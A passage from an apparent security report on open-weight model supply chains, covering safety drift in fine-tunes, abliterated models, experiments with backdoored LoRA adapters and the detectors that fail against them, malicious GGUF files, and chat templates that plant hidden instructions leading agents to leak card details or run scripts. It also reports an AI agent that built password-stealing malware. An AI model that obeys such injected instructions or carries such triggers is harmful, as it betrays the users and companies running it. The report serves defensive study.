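| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling other software | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
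| Abliterated | Removal of refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling other software | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Training on a "harm" dataset | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Guard model | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
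| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling other software | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

Han and Takahashi conclude that most public fine-tunes are worse overall than their instruct models, but their overall figure is a poor guide to safety behaviour. It averages all four axes, and the largest average loss in the Llama family, 9.5 points, was in general ability. The official Llama model scored only 16.9 on general ability, while random guessing would score 25 on one of the two benchmarks for that axis, a four-option multiple-choice test.

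### What the Llama average hides

The eight Llama models scored an average of 4.9 points below the official instruct model on safety. Two of the eight account for most of that gap, so the average doesn't represent the typical effect of fine-tuning.

The first is Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which is an ancestor of the instruct model, not a fine-tune of it. Han and Takahashi included it partly to see whether their patch would work on a model with no instruction training. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1, and removing Aegis-SFT-DPO as well lowers it to about 1.3. A buyer who relied on the 4.9-point average would have underestimated the loss for Aegis by more than nine points and expected a loss for Vikhr-Instruct, which improved by 6.2 points.

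Aegis may not be a case of drift. Han and Takahashi also measured how much a block of weights in a middle layer of each model differed from the same block in the instruct model. The difference was 18.3% for Meta's pre-instruction model, Aegis and code-instruct, and no more than 3.8% for the other Llama models. Aegis and code-instruct were most likely fine-tuned from the pre-instruction model, which would mean that neither ever had Meta's safety training to lose. The five remaining models, which probably do descend from the instruct model, lost an average of only 0.9 points.

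The Aegis and Vikhr models both have "Llama-3.2-1B" in their names, but a reviewer who looked up Meta's safety results would have read about a different branch of the model family. For a buyer, this is almost worse than drift. The Aegis card mentions content safety, and the model was trained on data from an Nvidia content-safety dataset. Vikhr's card has no safety note, though Han and Takahashi consider such notes a poor guide to how a model will behave.

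The Qwen family has an even wider spread. Its average safety score rose by only 0.7 points, but Sushi-Coder and Qwen3-1.7B-FC were 32 points apart. Qwen3-1.7B-FC did best on safety, but its Excess score (last column) fell from the parent's 46.4 to about 17, so at least part of its improvement came from refusing more requests of all kinds. All four Qwen models refused more harmless requests than their parent, by an average of 20.1 points.

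Internal measurements would not have distinguished the safe models from the unsafe ones here either. Sushi-Coder's safety score fell by 13.5 points, even though its refusal direction was almost the same as its parent's, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1.

### Larger models

Models with one or two billion weights are small compared with those most companies use, so Han and Takahashi added four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. Average safety changed little, rising by 1.4 points in the Llama group and falling by 2.3 in the Qwen group.

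The individual results again varied more. The most relevant model for an ordinary company is LeetCoder, an adapter trained on top of Llama-3.1-8B to solve programming exercises. Its safety score fell by 13.3 points and its cyber score by 14.9, while it became more willing to answer harmless requests. Seth and colleagues produced the same pattern in the laboratory when they trained Llama models on code, but LeetCoder was published for others to use. An Nvidia guard model from the same parent gained 11.9 points on safety and lost 9.2 on over-refusal, as might be expected of a model trained to spot harmful content.

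The safety scores of the 27-billion-parameter derivatives stayed closer to their parent's, ranging from 6.4 points lower, for a model with its refusals removed, to 1.6 points higher. There were only four of these models, and two were made specifically to weaken refusals, so the results cannot show that larger models resist drift.

### The trouble with the scoring

The abliterated 1-billion-weight Llama's safety score fell by only 1.9 points, and an 8-billion-weight model called "Uncensored" scored 3.8 points higher than its parent. These results are odd, because removing a model's refusals should make its safety score much lower.

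The edits may have failed in some cases. In one sample exchange, the small abliterated model refused to help encourage drug use, which suggests that its refusals had not been fully removed, despite its name. But "Uncensored" complied with the same request. Han and Takahashi also gave every model the same standing instructions to refuse unsafe or illegal requests. The models could behave quite differently if a company ran them with other instructions or none.

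The judges are a more serious weakness. Three language models labelled each answer, and the majority decided. Han and Takahashi checked the agreement on 275,966 answers from models that already had their patch. All three judges agreed on 22.4% of them. Each question had two possible labels, so judges choosing at random would all have agreed 25% of the time. Han and Takahashi argue that split votes are normal for ambiguous answers and still give a usable label. But with three judges and two labels, there is nearly always a majority, even if the judges choose at random.

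When another AI judge later checked a sample of the majority labels, it agreed with 79.2% of those on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 52.5% of those on a cyber benchmark. Readers can therefore put some trust in the Safety column but very little in the Cyber column. Individual labels can also be plainly wrong. The committee recorded a successful attack when one 27-billion-parameter coding model answered a harmful request with a string of punctuation marks.

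Han and Takahashi treat the point values as indicating only direction. That seems right for the large differences, such as the falls of 13 or 14 points, but a difference of two or three points could easily have the opposite sign with other judges.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that estimates of harmful compliance depended strongly on which judge scored borderline answers, and that benchmark design had a large effect on measured over-refusal. This may partly explain why Khan and colleagues' tests disagreed so often. Some of the contradictions probably reflect real differences between kinds of danger, but others may come from how the tests were designed or scored.

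### An older figure from a security vendor

Robust Intelligence found much larger effects in a test from the Llama-2 period. It reported in *Fine-Tuning Breaks Model Alignment and Introduces New Vulnerabilities* (2024) that fine-tuned models were "over 22 times more likely to produce a harmful response" than the original. The company, which Cisco later bought, sold AI security products.

Cisco's *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* compares Llama-2-7B with three derivatives, called AdaptLLM, that Microsoft researchers had published for biomedicine, finance and law. The testers used 250 jailbreak prompts and scored each answer from 0 to 4 for understanding, compliance and harmfulness. Average compliance rose from 0.54 for Llama-2-7B to about 1.7 for the derivatives. The share of answers with a harmfulness score above one rose from 1.6% to between 26.4% and 27.6%.

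Those percentages make a harmful response about 17 times more likely. The figure of 22 is a ratio of odds, meaning harmful answers divided by the rest:

(0.264 ÷ 0.736) ÷ (0.016 ÷ 0.984) ≈ 22

Cisco's post uses the two descriptions interchangeably. Even a 17-fold increase is very large, and with 250 prompts it means harmful answers rose from four to nearly 70, a difference far too big to be due to chance.

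It is less clear how far the result extends. The same group made all three derivatives with the same method, so they are closer to one observation than three. The method was further training on large amounts of specialist text, which can change a model more than a small adapter does. The parent is now several generations old, every prompt was a jailbreak, and the post ends by recommending Cisco's testing product. The test did show early on that a derivative made by a reputable laboratory for a respectable purpose could be much easier to misuse than its parent, but its results should not be used to estimate the risk of models that companies download today.

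Cisco later compared Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a published security model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on telling malicious PowerShell scripts from benign ones. (PowerShell is a language for automating tasks on Windows computers.) The security model's accuracy was 4.7% higher on the standard test, but it was easier to fool with rewritten scripts that did the same thing as the originals. A company that bought the model for this job would see the higher published score but could miss this weakness, which attackers would look for.

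### The case that most fine-tunes are no less safe

The evidence so far is compatible with a fairly relaxed view of the risk. Han and Takahashi tested 19 derivatives across the four families, not counting Meta's pre-instruction model. On safety, 11 scored within five points of their instruct model, three scored more than five points better, and five scored more than five points worse. One of those five had its refusals deliberately removed, and another, Aegis, probably never had Meta's safety training.

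Failure First, a group that sells related services, reports proportions close to those for Han and Takahashi's 19 models. It made 100 comparisons among 50 models from eight families, with a language model grading 24,477 results. Safety was significantly worse in 25 comparisons, significantly better in 17, and not significantly different in 58. The two groups chose and scored their models so differently that the match is mostly luck, but neither set of results suggests that safety usually collapses.

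Fine-tuning can also leave a parent model's resistance to attack nearly unchanged, as it did in Pandey and colleagues' laboratory models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that models of the same family tend to refuse and comply in similar ways across generations and sizes. That comparison does not measure the effects of fine-tuning by outside parties, but it gives a buyer some reason to treat the parent's behaviour as a first guess at the fine-tuned model's.

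This case rules out the claim that every fine-tuned model is dangerous, but it is a weaker reason to skip testing. Two models could behave differently and still show "no significant difference" in Failure First's count. If the results were spread evenly, each model had about 490, and a comparison of that size could miss a real difference of five percentage points. The 17 improvements are also less encouraging for buyers of fine-tuned instruct models, because Failure First attributes improvement to instruction training, which those models have already had. According to the same summary, third-party fine-tunes "universally" reduced safety. This is hard to reconcile with the 58 comparisons that showed no significant difference, unless few of them involved third-party fine-tunes or the reductions were too small to reach significance.

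More importantly, the relaxed view is about the average model, so a company can't rely on it to judge the particular model it runs. If about a quarter of derivatives are noticeably less safe, the buyer needs a way to identify them. Han and Takahashi could not do so from the task a model was tuned for, since two of the coding models lost more than 13 points and another lost about three. The safety notes on the model cards did not help either.

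"About a quarter" is also not an estimate of how common the problem is on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than most, and then deliberately added some that were built to be unsafe. The first choice may have lowered the figure and the second may have raised it, and nobody can say which had more effect. Khan and colleagues chose widely deployed models, which are closer to what companies use. None of these groups ran the ideal audit, which would pick models at random in proportion to their downloads, test each against the model it was actually fine-tuned from, and have people check a sample of the labels.

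### Models with their refusals removed on purpose

Some publishers set out to remove safety behaviour and advertise the fact. An abliterated model has had its weights edited to remove its tendency to refuse requests. "Uncensored" is a looser term that also covers merges, which blend the weights of several models, and models fine-tuned to comply.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything posted by 15 prolific publishers. They used GPT-5 to classify the 17,727 candidates, which identified 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models and 547 merges.

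Together that makes 12,182 entries, or about 0.4% of the 3 million models on the site, including many copies of the same weights. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports a lower figure for July 2026, with more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The two counts are consistent, since 10a Labs did not rely on publishers' tags.

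The supply of uncensored models has grown quickly because removing a model's refusals has become easy. Until late 2025, it took some knowledge of the model's internals. Then a free tool called Heretic reduced it to one command. According to 10a Labs, publishers released about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month afterwards.

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy does not ban models without refusals as such. These models will help with all of the prohibited activities, but their makers can say that they were not designed for them. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same publisher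 stayed up, behind a page of conditions that users must accept. A different publisher's version, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others. On this evidence, a model's presence on the site does not show that anyone has judged it acceptable.

Opinions differ on whether the site should host them. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such a collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys", and that making models available to everyone goes well beyond what a determined criminal could do alone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, replies that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the groundwork for abliteration, is torn. There are legitimate users, including security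 testers whose ordinary work resembles an attack and so triggers refusals from cautious models. But the models have become more capable. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test, complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

Taking down the original models would have a limited effect because copies would remain available. Other users had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, usually in a compressed format that runs on ordinary computers, and three accounts had made 52% of the copies. Many copies are also available through Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models.

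A company can acquire an uncensored model without choosing it, though it is unlikely to pick one called "abliterated" by mistake. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. Another 16% of the total were for processing documents, a kind of tool an office might adopt. Models from the uncensored Dolphin family power 30% of the projects, largely because Ollama lists them by default and a developer can add one with a single command. An employee who installs such a tool to summarise invoices may never see the model's name. Merges create a similar problem, because a model with an unremarkable name can have an uncensored ancestor, which the model card will reveal only if the publisher has mentioned it.

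## Experiments with deliberately backdoored adapters

The audits of published models could detect a fault only if one of their test prompts set it off. Such tests usually reveal safety drift, because it affects a wide range of requests, but they usually miss backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, which may be a rare word, an ordinary phrase or a topic.

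A good benchmark score is no evidence against a backdoor, because clean and backdoored models are about equally likely to pass a test on prompts without the trigger. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in a coding adapter for Llama-2-7B so that questions about OpenAI would draw answers mentioning Amazon. The backdoor worked 85% of the time, while a clean adapter never gave such answers. On a standard coding test, the backdoored adapter scored 19.4% and the clean one 19.8%, both better than the 17.4% of the model without an adapter.

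### How much poisoned data it takes

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) is the most detailed study of how these backdoors behave. The adapters in the study read messages sent to an AI system and label each one as harmless or as a prompt injection. A backdoored adapter labels a hostile message as harmless if a citation of a particular internet standard (an RFC) comes before it, so anyone who knew the citation could get past a company's filter.

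Lelle trained adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B on 546 clean examples plus varying numbers of poisoned ones. The adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples let through all 60 hostile test messages when they carried the trigger, while a clean adapter let through one. Both adapters were 95.7% accurate on ordinary messages.

The backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples, equal to 4.2% of the clean set, with an average success rate of 91.7% over three training runs. With fewer examples, the results varied a lot. The average was 31.1% with 15 examples and 78.9% with 21, but only 68.9% with 22, where the standard deviation was about 22 percentage points. Lelle attributes this variation to which examples were poisoned. But each run also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

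The 4.2% figure is not a general safety threshold. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, 15 poisoned examples (2.7%) were enough for a 96.1% success rate. On Llama-3.2-1B, 25 examples gave an average success rate of 70.6%, and one of the three runs reached only about 30%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, reducing the adapter's rank from 16 to 8 cut the success rate at 25 examples from 100% to 52.8% without lowering ordinary accuracy.

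The small number of bad examples needed matters to buyers mainly because it means an honest supplier could publish a backdoored adapter unknowingly. A supplier that collected a few hundred training examples from public sources could miss two dozen bad ones, and its own accuracy tests would not reveal them.

### Triggers that work beyond their exact wording

Lelle then tried 42 opening phrases on the finished adapters to see what else would set off the backdoor. An adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples, all using the same citation, also let hostile messages through 92% of the time when they cited other RFCs in the same form. RFC citations without a section number still worked 81% of the time, while citations of other technical standards in the same form worked only 20% of the time. The adapter responded mostly to the term "RFC" and much less to the general pattern of a technical citation.

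This helps a defender, who doesn't know the trigger. If only the exact phrase worked, finding it by guesswork would be almost hopeless, but if a family of related phrases works, any one of them can reveal the backdoor. Suppose that a share p of the phrases a tester might try would set it off. The chance that at least one of m independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^m

Two hundred tries have an 87% chance of finding a phrase that works if one in 100 does, but only a 0.02% chance if one in a million does.

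Lelle stresses that this advantage is limited because the family is narrow and hard to predict. A tester can't cover it with a general collection of official-sounding citations. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on the same data, responded mainly to "per", the first word of the trigger. Even a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked 85% to 90% of the time in the two runs that produced a working backdoor. Lelle also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a longer trigger made mostly of common words. Close variants of that phrase worked, but unrelated phrases worked no more than 3% of the time.

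### What probing and weight scanning caught

Lelle's behavioural test puts each of 21 opening phrases in front of known hostile messages and records r, the share that the adapter wrongly labels as harmless. It then calculates the average of r over all the phrases and the gap between the highest value and that average:

gap = max(r) − mean(r)

For a clean adapter, the highest value was 2% and the average was close to zero, so the gap was about 0.02. For an adapter trained on 25 poisoned examples, the highest value was 100% and the average was 30%, so the gap was 0.70.

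The weight scan examines an adapter's weights without running the model. Each Qwen adapter changes 196 matrices. Lelle measured the size of each change, adjusting for the dimensions of the matrix, and then calculated how much the sizes varied across the adapter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the sizes varied more in poisoned adapters than in clean ones.

The table shows how many poisoned adapters each method caught without flagging a clean one.

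| Adapters tested | Behavioural probing | Weight scan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, probes include RFC citations | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no RFC citations among the probes | 25 or 26 of 30, depending on the measure | 30 of 30 (uses no probes) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probes include RFC citations | 6 of 6 | 9 of 19 with the best measure |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3, but only with a different measure |
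| Qwen2.5-1.5B with the longer trigger, no related probes | 2 of 3, with the third borderline | Not reported |

The weight scan failed on the 7-billion-weight model because the random starting point of training affected the measurement more than the poison did. The scan's threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. When Lelle applied the rank-16 threshold to other ranks, it missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Behavioural probing, by contrast, worked on all three models with the same threshold.

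The lack of false alarms in the main comparison is weak evidence that the method avoids them. Lelle had only four clean adapters and set the thresholds at their highest scores, which guaranteed that none would be flagged. The tester also needs to know what a wrong answer looks like. This is easy in the one classification task Lelle tested, where every test message is hostile and a wrong answer is a failure to detect that. With a general assistant, a tester would have to guess the hidden misbehaviour as well as the trigger.

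### Detectors that read only the weights

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tried a more elaborate weight scan in February 2026. It relies on the fact that a rank-16 update to a matrix can be split into 16 independent channels, each with a strength called a singular value. If σ₁ is the largest, its share of the total is

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₁₆)

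With 16 equally strong channels, E would be 1/16, or about 0.06. A backdoor is often a simple rule linking one trigger to one response, so it might concentrate the update in a single channel and raise E. The detector combines E with four other measures: the strength of the largest channel, the overall size of the update, how evenly the strengths are spread, and how extreme the individual entries are. It computes all five for each of four attention matrices in one layer, and a standard statistical classifier turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score for the adapter.

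The researchers built a separate detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The detectors correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones in each family.

Zero false positives in 50 clean adapters is much better evidence than a test on only four, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2025) reports that a search for "LoRA" on Hugging Face returned more than 36,000 results in May 2025. At a 6% false-positive rate, scanning that many clean adapters would flag about 2,000 of them, so if real backdoors are rare, nearly all alarms would be false.

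The test adapters were new files, but they contained the same kinds of backdoor, with the same two triggers, as the adapters used to train the detectors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found that concentration was a better clue than the overall size of the update, while Lelle found that size was the best clue and that several measures of concentration were little better than chance. These results may conflict because the two studies used different tasks and examined different parts of the model, but they suggest that backdoors have no common signature in the weights and that each detector partly detects how its makers built their examples.

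In an earlier and larger study, *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) made 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a neural network to identify the backdoored ones from their weights. Its accuracy was between 98% and 100% when the test adapters resembled the training ones. When the researchers trained it on one type of attack and tested it on another, accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of 12 pairings; random guessing would give 50%. Training on three types raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

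Changes in rank did little harm to detection, but a change in the training method could make the detector fail. On adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, it gave every clean adapter a higher suspicion score than every backdoored one. Overall accuracy also counts missed backdoors and false alarms together. If half the adapters in a test are clean, a detector with 95% accuracy could still flag one clean adapter in ten.

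Sun and colleagues tested attackers who know about the detector, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not. They assumed that the attacker could train a copy of the detector and adjust an adapter's weights to fool the copy. They conclude that evading the detector does considerable damage to the adapter. That is true of the crudest adjustments, but in one setting, 65% of the adjusted adapters got past the detector, ordinary accuracy stayed at 97.1%, and the backdoor still worked 79% of the time on average. It is unclear from these averages whether the adapters that got through were the ones whose backdoors still worked, but an attacker could check that before publishing.

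### Merging and removal

A backdoor can survive when a user merges the adapter containing it with a clean one, as users often do to get the abilities of both. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with adapters for commonsense questions. After plain merging, the backdoor worked 55% of the time on average, ranging from 34% to 97% depending on which parts of the model the adapters changed. When the researchers designed the merge to preserve the backdoor, it worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on the questions was 84.8%, compared with 87.5% for the clean adapter alone. On a Mistral model with a different trigger arrangement, the backdoor worked 73% to 83% of the time after the designed merges.

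Merging is therefore not a way to remove a backdoor from an adapter. It also makes backdoors easier to distribute, since an attacker can train one and combine it with many useful adapters that others have published. Someone could also spread a backdoor unknowingly by merging a compromised adapter with another.

Merging an adapter into its parent model also makes weight scans harder, because they need the adapter's changes on their own. A company that has the exact parent can recover those changes by subtracting the parent's weights from the merged model's, but rounding the weights makes the result less precise.

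Removing a backdoor looks more promising. Sun and colleagues took a backdoored adapter that classified film reviews, blended its weights with the original model's and retrained it on clean examples. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 7.2%, close to the 4.6% error rate they report for a model with no backdoor, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 96.1%. The repair used 2,500 clean examples of each kind of review, and a company with that much good data might prefer to train its own adapter.

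### How likely an attack is

In all these experiments, researchers made the backdoored adapters themselves and used no model that a company had deployed. The experiments show that the attack is possible and cheap, but not how many backdoored adapters are on public hubs or whether any company runs one. Incident reports would be a poor guide to the number, because users have nothing to report until someone triggers a backdoor.

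Liu and colleagues call their version "one of the most practically threatening backdoor attacks" on language models. They argue that people have more reason to download a stranger's adapter than a stranger's full model, because adapters are small, easy to try and improve the model at some task. They accept that few people would download a stranger's full model when well-known developers offer better ones. Lelle's finding that the larger Qwen model needed fewer poisoned examples is evidence that the problem will not disappear as models grow.

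One reason to doubt the threat is that the attack depends on several conditions. A company has to choose the adapter and use it with the right parent model, and the trigger then has to reach it. A criminal could instead put malware in a model file or edit a chat template without training anything. Some published attacks are also less robust than they first appeared. When Li and colleagues tested several under the same conditions, attacks that edit a model's weights directly lost much of their effect on modern open models. A backdoor that had reportedly carried over between languages almost perfectly in larger models failed entirely in models with one to four billion weights. However, Lelle's simpler backdoors worked well on models that small, so this failure is not a reason to dismiss backdoor attacks in general.

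The simpler methods seem better for an attacker who wants quick access to as many companies as possible. A backdoor makes more sense when the attacker can send text to the model and benefits from a specific wrong answer. Adapters that filter hostile messages, screen for fraud or approve claims meet both conditions, so a company worried about backdoors should look first at the models it uses for such decisions.

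## Malware scans and incident reports from model hubs

Researchers made the backdoored adapters in those experiments, but attackers have also published malicious models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders that hold a model's files) on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan, for a security project called Malspark, found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads.

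All five malicious models used GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into a single file for people to run on their own machines. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. The five models therefore amount to about 1.5 per million repositories overall, or 22 per million GGUF repositories.

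Both rates depend on just two accounts. One, Mir2k, published two models with a Windows program hidden at the end of the file, in a part that model-loading software never reads. The chat template made the model begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the program, giving an attacker control of the computer. The other, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at security workers. When a message contained an everyday phrase such as "What is", their template added a fake instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This works only if the agent has permission to run commands.

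The download count is a poor guide to the number of victims. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) points out that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and that anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that prompts users to start it. But Faisal reports that the count later reached 2,807, and that a copy of one model was still available on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled all five. All five models had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, so a company that avoids such models would probably not have chosen them.

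### What the rates leave out

A scanner detects only the patterns its maker thought to include. Malspark's scan covered 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup, and Düzgün's tool also checks GGUF files for data hidden after the weights. Neither would detect a harmful Python script or a backdoor in the weights.

Earlier searches of GGUF models produced different counts. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson, of the software company Splunk, examined the templates of about 156,000 models listed in January 2026 and found nothing malicious. *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 models, reports 24 dangerous templates, or about 130 per million. Twenty of these try to run code on the user's machine, which works only if the software that loads the model is vulnerable. The other four change the model's answers without running code.

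The difference probably comes more from method than from a sudden rise in attacks. Hodgkinson grouped the templates until only about 50 were left to inspect, and the grouping could have hidden a small malicious change. *Canary* searches for dangerous constructions, whatever the publisher intended. One of the four answer-changing templates it found belongs to a model with "test" in its name and may have been an experiment.

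A scan on a single day also misses whatever the hub has already removed. The security firms Pluto Security and JFrog had reported 44 other malicious repositories in the preceding weeks, and Hugging Face had disabled many of them by 26 November. Attackers also use Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts separately from its models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports 3,501 Spaces in one campaign, none of which would appear in a scan of model repositories.

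### Why a poisoned chat template matters

An edited chat template can change a model's answers without changing its weights, so a buyer could confirm that the weights match the original developer's and still get altered answers.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured the effect on 18 models from seven families. Let m be the conversation, T(m) the text that the original template would produce from it, and P a hidden instruction. The altered template T′ then works like this:

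T′(m) = P + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would with a clean template, so an ordinary test can't detect the change. One trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With the trigger and the altered template together, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

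The attacker does not need to send the model anything, because customers and employees use phrases like that themselves. This removes one of the main obstacles to exploiting the adapter backdoors, whose triggers often have to come from the attacker.

Templates can also misdirect agents. In one test by Fogel and colleagues, an agent buying goods from a mock online shop sent the customer's card details to the attacker in all four trials with the trigger, then completed the purchase normally. On a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with one model, 69% with another and 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model either focused on the user's task or reached its token limit while still reasoning, and the researchers do not attribute the low figure to better safety behaviour.

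A template can change how often a model refuses requests, even when nobody intends harm. Fogel and colleagues found that a safety-minded template, combined with safety instructions from the operator, raised refusals of malicious prompts by an average of 12.5%. They also cite ChatBug, earlier work in which models answered requests they would otherwise refuse because the template used in deployment didn't match the one used in training. Volunteers make many of the GGUF copies that people run, because developers usually release only the full-size weights. A volunteer who packages a model with the wrong template could therefore accidentally weaken its refusals.

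An attacker can also change the template after a buyer has approved the model. Mir2k uploaded two models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced both templates with poisoned ones on 26 November. A company that reviewed either model on 25 November would have found a clean template. Unless it had pinned the version it approved, it would have received the poisoned template the next time its software fetched the latest version.

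The obvious defence is to compare the template inside the downloaded file with the one the original developer published. Checking the template on the model's web page isn't enough, because Pillar Security has shown that an attacker can display a clean template there while the file contains a different one. Fogel and colleagues worry that comparing templates would produce too many false alarms, since many organisations customise theirs for good reasons. That is a problem for a hub with thousands of different templates, but a company with a dozen models can review the changes itself.

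### Counterfeit models

Some malicious repositories contain no working model. In October 2026, Pluto Security reported 31 repositories from seven accounts that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and consisted of a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software, according to a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*). Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

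Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. This is fairly direct evidence that an organisation ran one of the counterfeit models, although the harm was stolen computing time and did not involve the model's answers.

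ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings on a case from November 2026. A new account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", a name that suggests an ordinary fine-tune of Meta's model, but the files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had created it and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. The leak revealed that an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

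Five hours later, the same account published a second malicious model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Up-to-date software would have blocked some of the first model's attack methods by default, but not the Python code that a user can allow a model to run.

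Both investigations benefited from the attackers' mistakes. The AI agent leaked its own keys, and Pluto Security found the first wave of fake Qwen2 models through backup files the attacker had left in a test account. More careful attackers may have gone unnoticed.

A buyer can't rely on popularity or a good model card to tell whether a model is genuine. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a fake copy of an OpenAI model. The publisher had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a program that fetched password-stealing malware. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that someone inflated the download count to make the model look trustworthy.

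### Flaws in the software that loads models

Some models need their own Python code to run. Hugging Face's loading software has a setting, "trust_remote_code", that allows this code to run, and the counterfeit Qwen2 models depended on it. The usual advice is to leave the setting off for unfamiliar models. In 2026, researchers found several flaws that let a repository run code even when the setting is off.

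One flaw was in Transformers, the Hugging Face library that many developers use to load language models. An attacker only had to put a malicious entry in the configuration file, and an ordinary loading command would run the attacker's code even with the setting off (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*, 2026). It affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x (Tarre, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, 2026).

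The security firm Zafran found three more bugs in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models with roughly seven million downloads a month. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, traces all three to the library checking for custom code at one point and loading the code at another. In one case the gap was about 0.3 seconds, long enough for an attacker to swap the configuration after the check. An attacker who controlled a popular repository could catch some users by briefly switching to a malicious configuration and then restoring the original, which would leave little for a later reviewer to find.

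Hugging Face fixed the Diffusers flaws on 1 May 2026. Keeping its loading software up to date protects a company against the known flaws, but it also makes sense to open an unfamiliar model for the first time on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

### What file scanning covers

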